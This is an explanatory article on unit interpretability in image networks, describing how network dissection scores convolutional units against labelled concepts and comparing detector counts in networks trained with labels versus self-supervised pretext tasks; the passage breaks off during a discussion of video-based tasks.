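# Unit interpretability in image networks trained with and without labels

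## How a unit is scored as a concept detector

An image network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a picture, or the output of the layer below it, and computes a large set of numbers. Some of those numbers track things people have a word for. One may rise wherever the picture shows a car, another on grass, and another on anything striped. Researchers who study unit interpretability look for such cases, name what each number tracks, and count them. Many of the known cases come from networks trained on pictures that people had sorted into labelled classes, so the labels might be responsible for them. This raises the question of whether a network trained without labels also develops single units for things people name.

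In a convolutional network, a unit is one channel of a layer, meaning a single filter that the network applies with the same weights at every position in the picture. Its output is a coarse grid of activations, high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Much of the evidence concerns AlexNet, a network from 2012. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reports that AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, each of which produces a 13 by 13 grid of values per picture. In a network without channels, a unit is one coordinate of a layer's output vector. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any function that turns an input into a single number, which includes weighted combinations of channels. The narrow sense is the useful one here because the dispute is about whether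 a concept is represented by one channel or by many.

### Training with labels and without

Supervised training uses labels that people supplied. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training pictures, each labelled with one of 1,000 object classes, while Places has pictures labelled by type of scene, such as kitchen or coast. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its final output matches these labels as often as possible. The labels apply only to that output, and the procedure doesn't assign a meaning to any unit in conv5. A network trained on Places develops units that respond to cars even though it gets no object labels.

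Self-supervised training computes its targets from the data. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, borrowed the idea from work on text, where a model learns about words by predicting their neighbours. Their network receives two patches cut from the same picture and predicts which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. The program that cuts the patches also records the answer, so nobody has to label anything. They called the task a "pretext" because the answer is not wanted for its own sake. They hypothesized that a network cannot do the task well without learning to represent objects and their parts. For example, to place an ear relative to an eye, it helps to have some representation of a head. They trained on ImageNet pictures without using the labels, although people had still chosen the pictures.

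Researchers have since invented dozens of pretext tasks. The survey *Self-supervised Visual Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) sorts them into four families. In the first, the network generates images or video. The second uses spatial or temporal context and includes the patch task and jigsaw puzzles. In the third, a program produces the targets automatically, such as the outlines of moving objects. Tasks in the fourth relate pictures to another kind of signal.

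None of these tasks has an objective that explicitly favours detecting objects. Doersch and colleagues asked how one could write such an objective when no object has a label. Earlier work had already shown that a network can still learn a unit that detects a nameable thing. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to reconstruct 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. They then tested how well a simple threshold on each neuron's activation separated faces from everything else in 37,000 pictures, about a third of them faces. The best neuron classified 81.7% correctly. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74%. When they removed the training frames in which a face-finding program had found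 a face and trained again, the best neuron's score dropped to 72.5%, so the faces in the data mattered even though they were unlabelled.

This shows that it can happen but gives much less evidence about how often, because Le and colleagues chose the concept first and then searched the whole network for the unit that matched it best. They repeated the search for cat faces and human bodies and found units for both. To compare one kind of training with another, one has to start with each unit in a layer, find which of a long list of concepts it matches best, and decide by a fixed rule whether the match is good enough to count.

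### The scoring procedure

People can judge by eye which concept a unit detects. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues showed paid online workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated a unit, and asked them to name the common theme, mark the exceptions, and say whether the theme was a colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. This method works, but it needs new human judgements for every unit of every network. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) avoided this by assembling one collection of pictures in which people had already marked where each concept appears, and automatically comparing every unit with those marks.

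The collection is Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". It merges five existing data sets into 63,305 images with 1,197 concepts in six categories: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels outline a concept pixel by pixel, but texture and scene labels cover the whole image. A program assigns the colour labels. A unit gets no credit for detecting a concept that Broden doesn't label.

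The first step in scoring is to run every Broden picture through the trained network, without changing its weights, and store each unit's activation grid. For one conv5 unit of AlexNet, this gives 169 values per picture, or about 10.7 million over the whole collection.

Next, each unit gets a threshold of its own. For unit $k$, network dissection picks the level $T_k$ that the unit's activation $a_k$ exceeds at 0.5% of all locations in all pictures:

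$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

For the conv5 unit, about 53,000 of its 10.7 million values exceed the threshold, which is less than one grid cell per picture on average. Some pictures will have a cluster of high cells and many will have none. Setting the threshold this way removes differences of scale. A unit whose activations run into the hundreds and one whose activations never pass 2 are both judged on the top half per cent of their activations, even if they come from different networks.

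A 13-by-13 grid is far coarser than a pixel outline, so the procedure enlarges the grid to the size of the label mask by interpolating between neighbouring values. It then sets each pixel of the enlarged map to one if the activation there reaches $T_k$, and to zero otherwise. The resulting mask, $M_k(x)$, marks the pixels in picture $x$ that the unit picks out. Broden supplies the other mask, $L_c(x)$, which marks the pixels that people labelled as concept $c$.

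The score compares the two masks by intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars denote pixel counts. The numerator is the area that both masks share, and the denominator is the area that at least one of them covers, so identical masks score 1 and masks that don't overlap score 0. The score is a single ratio of sums over pictures rather than an average of per-picture ratios, so a picture with a large car weighs more than one with a small car. The sums include only pictures that have some label of the same category as $c$. For example, most of Broden's street scenes have no texture labels, and counting every pixel of those scenes as "not striped" would lower a stripe unit's score because of missing labels.

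Each unit has 1,197 scores, one for each concept, and network dissection keeps only the highest. If that score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. If the concept is an object, the unit is an object detector. A unit that exceeds 0.04 on several concepts still counts only once, so a unit that scores 0.06 for a texture and 0.05 for a kind of animal would count as a texture detector, not an object detector.

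### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that across all pictures with object labels, a unit's mask covers 200,000 pixels, the label "car" covers 300,000, and the two share 40,000. The union is 200,000 + 300,000 − 40,000 = 460,000 pixels, with the shared pixels subtracted so that they are counted only once. The IoU is 40,000/460,000 = 0.087. If no other concept has a higher IoU with this unit, the unit is a car detector.

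If the masks share only 15,000 pixels, the union grows to 485,000 and the IoU falls to 0.031. The unit then does not count as a car detector, although it may well respond to cars more than any other unit in the layer.

The cut-off of 0.04 is low, but it is more than ten times the score expected by chance. If the pictures contain 40 million pixels, so that the unit's mask takes up exactly its allotted 0.5%, then cars fill 0.75% of the total area, and a mask scattered at random would share about 1,500 pixels with them and score 0.003. To pass, a unit with a mask of this size must share a little over 19,000 pixels with "car", which is less than a tenth of its mask. Even in the successful case, four fifths of the mask covers something other than a car. Some of the missing overlap is presumably due to the coarse grid, since a blurred patch cannot follow the outline of a car however well it is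 placed.

Real scores are of similar size. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of talk slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, shows a conv5 unit of a Places-trained AlexNet that matches "car" with an IoU of 0.13 and another that matches "road" at 0.15. A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in VGG-16, a deeper network trained to classify scenes, that matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. A single threshold on the unit's peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from the other ImageNet classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, although the network had never trained on those pictures. One unit, presumably published because it worked, proves little about the rest, but it shows that a unit with a score in this range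 can find its object quite reliably while outlining it badly.

The exact cut-off is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that changing it alters how many units count as detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable, and comparisons of training methods depend on that ranking. Individual counts are less stable. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a later and faster version of the code, gives slightly different results from the original only because it enlarges the activation grids with a different function.

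In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues kept the cut-off at 4% but took the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. They also replaced the human outlines with the output of a segmentation network that marks 1,825 concepts. That network's output is rough, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects. Detector counts from the two versions should not be compared.

### Why overlap, and not just the strongest pictures

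A simpler way to score a label is to take the pictures that activate a unit most and measure what share of them contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy case to show what goes wrong with this score. In their example, there are six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Every picture that activates the unit shows a pet, but every one also shows an animal, so both labels get a score of 1. Measuring the share of a concept's pictures that activate the unit makes the opposite mistake, giving "dog", "cat" and "pet" a score of 1. IoU gives 1 only to "pet", with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat", because it lowers a label's score both for pictures that activate the unit without showing the concept and for pictures that show the concept without activating the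 unit.

They turned this into two tests for any scoring rule. One randomly deletes half of the correct concept's labels, and the other adds labels that don't belong. A sound rule should give a lower score in both tests. Five of the 18 rules passed, including IoU. They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, so IoU can still miss things, which is a separate issue from whether it can distinguish "pet" from "animal".

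### Detectors and unique detectors

Several units in one layer often match the same concept. In the Places-trained AlexNet, conv5 units 144 and 200 both have "mountain" as their best label, with scores of 0.13 and 0.11. One can count these as two detectors or as one detected concept. Network dissection reports both counts and calls the number of distinct concepts the number of "unique detectors".

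In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba give the two counts for object detectors in two architectures, each trained once on Places and once on ImageNet.

| Network and training data | Object detectors (units) | Unique object detectors (concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet, Places | 774 | 84 |
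| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 75 |

After training on Places, 81 of AlexNet's 256 conv5 units are object detectors, but they cover only 40 different objects, an average of about two units per object. After training on ImageNet, 49 units detect 21 different objects. Dogs have the most detectors in the ImageNet-trained networks, and water has the most in the Places-trained AlexNet.

For AlexNet, both counts give the same ranking, with Places first. For ResNet, a much deeper network, the rankings differ because training on ImageNet gives more object detectors, while training on Places gives detectors for more kinds of object. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) prefer to summarize a network by its unique count because, they argue, it better reflects the variety of concepts a layer covers. That seems right for measuring how many concepts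 have a detector, though a layer with thirty good dog detectors and no others would score only 1.

In both architectures, training on Places produces more unique object detectors than training on the other data set, even though Places has labels only for scenes. Zhou and colleagues found "quite different" object vocabularies in the networks trained on the two data sets. Their 2014 study offered the explanation that scenes are made of objects. Whether or not that is right, the AlexNet result is enough to rule out the simplest explanation, that a unit for cars exists because someone labelled the cars.

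### Whether people accept the labels

An automatic label is only worth counting if a person who looks at the unit would agree with it. Bau and colleagues checked this in 2017 on an AlexNet trained on Places, using descriptions that people had written for the same units in the 2014 study. They first set aside the units that people could not make sense of. For each unit, three people had written a short phrase after seeing the image regions that activated it most. New raters then judged whether the chosen phrase was valid, and it was for 194 of the 256 units at conv5.

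For each of those 194 units, raters saw fifteen pictures with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a given word or phrase described most of the regions. The phrases came from the human descriptions and from network dissection, in random order, and the raters did not know the source of each. They accepted 91% of the human-written descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels.

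The gap between human and automatic labels is wider at conv1, the first layer, where raters accepted 82% of the human labels and 37% of the automatic ones. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden, whose colour and texture words fit only a minority of what people see in that layer. Sometimes the two labels differ but neither is absurd. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk".

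Zhou and colleagues broke the conv5 figures down by type of concept. For the 114 object units, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human ones. For the 23 texture units, they accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human ones. The automatic labels were much more reliable for objects than for textures, although 23 units is a small sample. This matters because texture detectors were the most common kind in the pretext-trained networks.

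The 71% comes from raters who saw only the regions that activated each unit most, and Oikarinen and colleagues point out that on this kind of evidence "animal" passes as easily as "pet". The rating and the IoU therefore partly compensate for each other's limits, since the rating tests whether a label makes sense to a person and the IoU tests whether it is too broad or too narrow. The network had also been trained on scene labels, so applying its acceptance rate to networks trained on colourization or jigsaw puzzles is an assumption, and a shaky one if their units fall mostly in the category where the labels did worst.

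## Twelve pretext-trained networks compared with ImageNet and Places networks

In 2017 Bau and colleagues applied network dissection to ten networks trained on pretext tasks and compared them with networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels. The 2018 journal version, by Zhou and colleagues, raised the number of pretext networks to twelve. For each task, they selected a recent published model and scored it without changing it. The table uses the short names from their charts.

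| Name | Kind of data | What the network learns to do | First tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| context | still images | place one patch of a picture relative to another | 2017 |
| puzzle | still images | put the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order | 2017 |
| colorization | still images | restore the colours of a grey picture | 2017 |
| crosschannel | still images | predict some channels of a picture, such as its colour, from the others | 2017 |
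| contextencoder | still images | fill in a missing region (inpainting) | 2018 |
| egomotion | views from a moving camera | relate changes in the view to the camera's own motion | 2017 |
| moving | views from a moving camera | work out how the camera moved between two views | 2017 |
| videoorder | video | judge whether frames are in the right order | 2017 |
| tracking | video | recognize a tracked patch in a later frame | 2017 |
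| objectcentric | video | learn from object-like regions of the frames | 2017 |
| audio | video with sound | predict the ambient sound that goes with a frame | 2017 |
| transinv | video | follow patterns that stay recognizable as the view changes | 2018 |

The journal paper's table of models lists only eleven pretext networks. It omits the inpainting network, although the text counts it and the project page links to a set of results for it. The table also puts transinv under AlexNet, whereas the text gives its architecture as VGG. All the others use AlexNet or a close derivative.

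Four AlexNets were trained with labels: one on ImageNet, one on Places205 (2.4 million pictures in 205 scene classes), one on Places365 (1.6 million pictures in 365 classes), and one on ImageNet and Places365 together. A fifth AlexNet was untrained, with random weights. The researchers scored every network at its last convolutional layer (conv5 in AlexNet) because they found the most detectors for objects and other high-level concepts there.

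Keeping to one architecture matters because detector counts depend heavily on architecture, as the gap between ResNet and AlexNet showed. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the number of unique detectors may favour large networks. This is not a problem among standard AlexNets, whose conv5 layers are all the same size. The exception, transinv, uses VGG, which probably raised its count if anything, since label-trained VGG networks have more unique detectors than label-trained AlexNets.

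### What the comparison found

Of the training sets tested on AlexNet, Places365 gave the most unique detectors, and Places205 gave more than ImageNet. The pretext networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. Bau and colleagues write on the project page that results vary widely between pretext tasks and that "none approaches" the level reached with ImageNet or Places labels. They infer that a pretext task is a much weaker source of nameable units than a large labelled data set. They also suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires, partly because the colourization network, which sees only grey pictures, had almost no colour detectors.

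The ranking is unlikely to be due to luck. The twelve pretext networks and the AlexNets trained on ImageNet, Places205 and Places365 make fifteen networks. If labels had no bearing on the number of detectors and every ordering were equally likely, the three labelled networks would fill the top three places once in 455 times. Random variation between training runs also seems to be small. When Bau and colleagues retrained the Places205 network several times from different random starting weights, the repeats had similar numbers of detectors, both in total and by distinct concept. The argument is weak in assuming that the networks were otherwise comparable, because they also differed in training pictures and other settings.

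### Counts for three of the networks

Both papers present the detector counts as bar charts, and neither ranks the pretext tasks in its text. The project website, which MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) hosts, gives exact numbers on results pages for individual networks. Each page lists every unit in a layer with its best label and IoU, with the totals in the page title. The page for the sound network is titled *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The pages for the two networks that learned from camera motion are titled *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* (the "moving" network) and *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* (the "egomotion" network). Tallying the listed detectors by category gives the following counts, with the number of different concepts in brackets.

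| Network | All detectors | Object | Scene | Part | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| audio | 48 (21) | 7 (5) | 1 (1) | 3 (2) | 37 (13) | 0 |
| moving | 60 (16) | 9 (4) | 0 | 0 | 40 (9) | 11 (3) |
| egomotion | 37 (13) | 2 (1) | 2 (1) | 0 | 29 (10) | 4 (1) |

None of the three has a material detector. Textures make up only 47 of Broden's 1,197 concepts, about 4%, but they account for 67% to 78% of the detectors in these networks. Many of those detectors have the same label. In the "moving" network, for example, 11 units have "lined" as their best label and another 10 have "banded".

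The 768 conv5 units in the three networks detect seven different objects in total: sky, grass, sea, road, mountain, tree and car. Most are stretches of landscape that fill a large part of a picture, and only the car is compact and movable. A single AlexNet detects 21 objects after training on ImageNet labels and 40 after training on Places365.

How big the gap looks depends on what one counts. Two MIT CSAIL pages give totals across all categories for an AlexNet trained on Places205. After 1.2 million iterations of 256 pictures each, the network had 102 detectors for 64 concepts (*102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*). After 2.4 million, it had 99 detectors for 61 concepts (*99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*). The Places205 network in the main comparison was trained for 300,000 iterations, so these totals are only a rough guide to its score.

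On these figures, training on scene labels produces about two to three times as many detectors as each of the three pretext tasks, and three to five times as many distinct concepts. The gap is much wider for objects, where the Places365 network has nine times as many detectors as the best of the three pretext networks and about forty times as many as the worst. So a pretext network can have a fair number of units that match a Broden concept but very few that match an object.

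Labelled training also seems to produce detectors for a wide range of concepts before the last convolutional layer. MIT CSAIL reports *110/384 units covering 40 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, apparently for conv3 of the AlexNet trained on ImageNet and Places together. These detectors cover about twice as many concepts as the sound network's detectors at conv5, two layers later, although conv3 has 50% more units than conv5.

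### Whether the cut-off creates the gap

The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention, but the results pages also list the units that fail it, so we can check whether the pretext networks have many object units just below it. If we count every unit whose score rounds to 0.03 or more, a cut-off of about 0.025, the number of object detectors rises from 7 to 19 in the sound network, from 9 to 17 in "moving" and from 2 to 10 in "egomotion". All three are still far below the ImageNet network's 49 object detectors, which were counted at the stricter cut-off of 0.04.

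The object detectors that pass are also weak. In these three networks, the highest score for any object is 0.07, from two sky units in "moving". That is about half what the car and road units score in the Places-trained AlexNet. Texture units in the pretext networks score much higher, up to 0.14 for "lined", so not every unit in these networks matches Broden poorly.

These three networks are not representative of the twelve, since all three learned from video or from a moving camera. Their counts are consistent with the general finding about textures and objects, but can't be used to estimate how many object detectors a jigsaw or inpainting network has.

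### The untrained network

The AlexNet with random weights shows how many detectors a network has before training. Even a random filter responds more strongly to some patterns than to others, so with 1,197 concepts, a unit might match one by accident. Accidental matches are a bigger concern for textures such as stripes and grids than for objects such as cars. If many random units passed the cut-off for textures, some of the texture detectors in a pretext network would be weak evidence of what it had learned.

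Neither paper discusses the untrained network's result in its text. However, Bau and colleagues also scored the Places205 network at many points during training, which shows how a network changes from random weights. Object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 iterations, when the network had processed 2.56 million images, slightly more than one pass through Places205. The object detectors therefore come from training rather than from AlexNet's structure. Some units start detecting a concept earlier. Zhou and colleagues followed one unit that already detected snowy mountains, which Broden counts as a scene, at iteration 2,446.

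In the same snapshots, Bau and colleagues found no evidence that conv5 units became texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors. Two units that first detected roads switched, one to cars and the other to airplanes, but Broden counts roads as objects too. This is evidence against another possible explanation of the gap, that every network learns textures first and objects later, and a pretext task just stops at an earlier stage. That explanation is a poor description of a layer in which three quarters of the detectors respond to textures. The snapshots come from a single labelled network, however, so they can't exclude the possibility that some pretext tasks would produce object detectors after much longer training.

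### A network trained on captions

ImageNet and Places labels each assign one class to a picture. Zhou and colleagues also tried a looser form of supervision, in which the target is a sentence. They trained a ResNet18, which is smaller than the ResNet in the earlier comparison, from scratch on COCO, whose pictures each have five human-written captions. The ResNet18 passed its output to an LSTM, a second network that generated a caption. They trained the two networks together to match the human-written captions. Zhou and colleagues then scored the last convolutional layer of the ResNet18 and found many object detectors.

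They take this as a sign that captions carry high-level information about a picture, which seems right. A caption typically names a few of the things in view and what they are doing, so a network that can't recognize those things will have trouble predicting the words. The result also means that object detectors can appear without people sorting pictures into a fixed list of classes. But people still write the captions, so this is not evidence about training without labels.

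The experiment also doesn't measure how much the captions contributed. It didn't compare the captioning network with a ResNet18 trained on a pretext task, and almost all the pretext networks were AlexNets. Since a ResNet can have many more object detectors than an AlexNet trained on the same labels, some of the captioning network's detectors may be due to its architecture. The pictures could matter as well, because those in COCO were chosen to show common objects in everyday surroundings. A fair test would be to train the same ResNet18 on the same COCO pictures twice, once with the captions and once with a pretext task such as solving jigsaws.

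### Detector counts and accuracy on new tasks

Researchers usually judged pretext networks by how useful their features were for another task. Bau and colleagues asked whether networks with more object detectors also do better on that measure. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on the activations of its last convolutional layer. The pictures came from action40, a data set of people doing things such as gardening or fishing. They then plotted each network's accuracy, averaged over the classes, against its number of unique object detectors.

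Networks with more concept detectors tended to have features that were better at telling classes apart. Zhou and colleagues found the same positive correlation on three more data sets, two of scenes (indoor67 and sun397) and one of objects (caltech256). They suggest that training tasks that encourage more concept detectors may also improve a network's ability to distinguish classes.

The plots support this much less strongly than the word "correlation" implies. According to the captions in both papers, the networks clearly form two clusters, one trained with labels and one without. The networks trained with labels have more object detectors and are much more accurate. That difference between the clusters produces a positive overall correlation, whatever the relationship between detectors and accuracy within each cluster.

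To see why, let $D$ be a network's number of unique object detectors and $A$ its accuracy, and let $p$ be the share of the networks that trained with labels. The covariance of $D$ and $A$ over all the networks then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D,A) = W + p(1-p)\,(\bar D_L - \bar D_U)(\bar A_L - \bar A_U)$$

Here $\bar D_L$ and $\bar A_L$ are the averages for the labelled networks, and $\bar D_U$ and $\bar A_U$ are those for the unlabelled ones. $W$ is the average covariance within the two groups, weighted by group size. The second term depends only on the differences between the group averages. If the labelled group is higher on both averages, that term is positive, and it can be large even when $W$ is zero.

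As an invented example, suppose three pretext networks have 2, 4 and 6 unique object detectors and accuracies of 30%, 33% and 30%, while three labelled networks have 30, 40 and 50 detectors and accuracies of 55%, 58% and 55%. Within each group, the network with the most detectors is exactly as accurate as the one with the fewest, and $W$ is zero. The group averages differ by 36 detectors and 25 percentage points, so the second term is 0.25 × 36 × 25 = 225. The correlation over all six networks is 0.94. It would still be 0.92 if the labelled accuracies were 58%, 56% and 54%, so that labelled networks with more detectors were less accurate.

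Training with labels could easily produce both differences independently. A network trained to sort pictures into human classes has already learned a task very close to the new ones, since action40, sun397 and caltech256 also use human classes. That training could raise accuracy whether or not any single unit represents a car. One could test whether detectors themselves matter by looking at the correlation among the pretext networks alone, or among labelled networks of one architecture, but neither paper reports a coefficient for either group.

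The papers report mixed results for the labelled networks. On action40, the best features came from the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, although the one trained on Places365 has more unique object detectors. On the other three data sets, networks did better when their training pictures resembled the new ones. Places-trained networks were better on the two scene sets, and ImageNet-trained networks were better on caltech256, an object set. Zhou and colleagues respond that accuracy must also depend on how well the detected concepts suit the new task. That is plausible, but it implies that the number of detectors alone is a poor guide to accuracy among good networks.

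Depth is another confound, because the labelled cluster contains much deeper networks than AlexNet and the pretext cluster has almost none. Zhou and colleagues rank the architectures by number of unique detectors, from most to fewest, as ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks also classify better. In their slides, the error rates are 15.3% for AlexNet, 8.5% for VGG, 7.8% for GoogLeNet and 4.4% for ResNet. Ranking these four by error rate gives the same order except that VGG and GoogLeNet swap places. Even a clear upward trend among the labelled networks could therefore come from depth.

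There is also direct evidence that a layer can lose most of its detectors without becoming less informative. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 conv5 units of the Places205 network with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. A linear classifier should be just as accurate on the rotated layer as on the original, because it can adjust its weights to compensate.

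## What each visual pretext task asks for and which units it produced

In 2017, Bau and colleagues only hypothesized that units represent what a task requires. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues wrote that the results suggest this, although both papers base the idea on the same example, the colourization network. Judging the explanation requires knowing what the network must do in each task and which cues are enough to do it, because a task designed to require object recognition often has an easier solution.

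Eleven of the twelve tasks are purely visual. Three train the network to restore content removed from a picture, two train it to work out how the pieces of a picture fit together, and six use video or a moving camera.

### Restoring colour and missing regions

A colourization network predicts the colours of a grey picture. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) describe each pixel by one number for lightness and two for colour, and the network predicts the colour numbers from the lightness. Any colour photograph supplies both the input and the correct answer, so they could train the network on the 1.3 million ImageNet pictures without using the labels.

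Squared distance between the predicted and true colours works badly as a loss here because many things come in several colours, and the prediction that minimizes the average squared distance is the mean. Suppose half of all apples have the colour values (60, 40) (red) and half have (−40, 40) (green). The best prediction for any apple is then (10, 40), a dull ochre that no apple in the data has. Earlier colourization networks used losses of this kind, and their pictures looked washed out.

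Zhang and colleagues therefore turned the task into classification. They divided the colour plane into a grid, kept the 313 cells that contain displayable colours, and had the network output a probability for each cell at every pixel. The loss is a weighted cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_{i} v_i \sum_{q=1}^{313} Z_{i,q} \log \hat Z_{i,q}$$

Here $\hat Z_{i,q}$ is the probability that the network gives to colour $q$ at pixel $i$, and $Z_{i,q}$ is the target, which is spread over the five cells nearest to the true colour. The weight $v_i$ is larger for rare colours. Without it, the dull colours of clouds, pavement, dirt and walls would dominate the loss, because they fill most of the area in most photographs. With the paper's settings, a very rare colour gets about 50 times the weight of a colour 50 times as common as average.

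Both objects and surfaces can help a network predict colour. Grass is usually green and the sky is usually blue, and a network can recognize either from its texture or its place in the picture. To predict that a ladybird is red, a network has to detect something about the ladybird, but the task doesn't require it to detect objects everywhere. On unweighted pixel accuracy, painting every pixel grey scored 89.1%, and Zhang and colleagues' full method scored 89.5%. On a measure that counts rare colours as much as common ones, the scores were 58.0% and 67.3%.

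The predicted colours also help a classifier to identify objects. A VGG network trained on real colour photographs classified 68.3% of such photographs correctly, 52.7% of grey versions, and 56.0% of grey versions that the colourization network had coloured, so the added colours recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy. They can't add information to the picture, since the network computed them from the grey version, but they apparently put some of what the grey version shows into a form that the classifier can use. Colourization therefore involves some information about objects. The colourization network's typical failures include inconsistent colours across distant parts of a picture and a default sepia tone in complicated indoor scenes, as one might expect if it relies on local texture.

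Zhang and colleagues built a deep network to produce good-looking colour pictures, and also trained an AlexNet to colourize, for 450,000 iterations, so that they could compare the task with other pretext tasks. Bau and colleagues dissected an AlexNet. Most of its detectors are for textures, though it also has units for people's heads. Zhou and colleagues find the textures unsurprising because recognizing textures may be good enough for colouring a picture. The loss supports this explanation because it adds up errors over pixels, so a unit for a surface that covers half the picture can reduce it more than a unit for a small object, even with extra weight on rare colours. Units for heads may help because skin and hair have a fairly narrow range of colours.

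Cross-channel prediction extends the same idea. The network that Bau and colleagues tested is a split-brain autoencoder, a later design by the same three researchers. One half of the network predicts colour from lightness, and the other predicts lightness from colour. Joining their outputs gives a layer in which some units receive only lightness and the rest receive only colour.

Inpainting trains a network to fill in a region removed from a picture. The network has an encoder, which compresses the damaged picture, and a decoder, which produces the missing pixels. Bau and colleagues scored the encoder. The main loss is the squared distance between the predicted and real pixels, which has the same averaging problem as in colourization, so the filled regions tend to be blurry. Context encoders therefore add a second loss, from another network that learns to tell real fillings from generated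 ones.

A network can partly fill a hole in an image by continuing the surrounding colours and textures. If the hole is always a square in the middle, the encoder can use an even simpler cue by learning features for the square's border, which are useless on undamaged images. Varying the hole's shape and position removes the fixed border, but the network can still continue textures, which is the correct way to fill a hole in a lawn.

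Bau, Zhou and their colleagues illustrate typical units only for the pretext networks trained on sound, jigsaws, colourization and tracking. For the inpainting and cross-channel networks, they report how many detectors of each type appeared but don't discuss which concepts these detected.

### Restoring the layout of a picture

In context prediction, the two-patch task of Doersch and colleagues, a network predicts which of eight positions one patch occupies relative to the other, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. The loss is cross-entropy over the eight positions. Two copies of the same convolutional layers, with identical weights, process one patch each, and only the layers after them compare the results.

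In this design, a conv5 unit's input during training is always a single small patch of the picture. The unit is useful if it detects something that helps the later layers predict where that patch belongs, such as an animal's ear, the lower edge of a wheel, or sky.

Doersch and colleagues had to block several shortcuts in this task. If the patches touch, a line can continue from one into the other, and the network can match line ends without recognizing anything. To prevent this, they left a gap between the patches and shifted each patch by a small random amount so that lines would no longer meet exactly.

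The network then learned another shortcut, which relied on the camera lens. A lens bends light of different wavelengths by slightly different amounts, an effect called chromatic aberration. In many photographs the green part of the image is very slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, so edges away from the centre have faint green and magenta fringes. The size and direction of the fringes depend on the edge's position in the frame. A network that detects them can estimate where each patch was in the frame and subtract to get the relative position, even if both patches show only gravel.

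Doersch and colleagues tried two ways to remove the colour fringes. One shifts green and magenta towards grey. The other randomly drops two of the three colour channels and replaces them with noise. Both damage the colour information in the input, which could also reduce the number of units that respond to colour. If a context-prediction network had few colour detectors, the cause might be this preprocessing rather than the task of predicting positions.

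Noroozi and Favaro's 2016 jigsaw task divides an image into a three-by-three grid, shuffles the nine tiles, and trains the network to identify the shuffle. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, so the network classifies among a much shorter fixed list, again with a cross-entropy loss. The same convolutional layers process each tile separately before later layers combine the results. Using nine tiles makes the task less ambiguous than using two. Two patches of a dog's fur may fit together in several ways, but few orders remain plausible when other tiles show the head and a paw.

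The jigsaw task also has shortcuts. A network could place the tiles by matching edges that continue from one tile to the next, by using chromatic aberration, or by comparing brightness and contrast, which tend to be similar in neighbouring tiles. To block these shortcuts, Noroozi and Favaro left random gaps between the tiles, shifted the colour channels against each other, and adjusted each tile to the same average and spread of pixel values.

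These precautions make a network rely more on what the patches show, but it does not necessarily need to detect objects. Sky is usually above grass, so a network can put two tiles in order using two texture units. An ear and an eye are harder to arrange by texture, so units for parts are presumably more useful there. The dissection results broadly fit this explanation. Zhou and colleagues found some part and object detectors in the jigsaw network, including units for heads, and suggest that these help it align the parts of objects and scenes.

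There may also be a technical reason. Zhang and colleagues note that the jigsaw network they compared with their own uses a modified AlexNet whose feature maps are 5.6 times as large as the original's. If Bau and colleagues scored a version with this finer grid, its units could outline small things such as heads more closely and pass the IoU cut-off more easily, regardless of what they had learned in training.

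### Learning from video and moving cameras

Two of the tasks use a camera's own motion. The "moving" network receives two views and predicts how the camera moved and turned between them. The designers divided the possible movements into ranges, which makes this another classification task. The "egomotion" network has to represent pictures in such a way that the same camera movement always changes the representation in the same way. If $z(x)$ is the representation of a view $x$, and $x'$ is the view after a movement $g$, the loss favours

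$$z(x') \approx M_g\, z(x)$$

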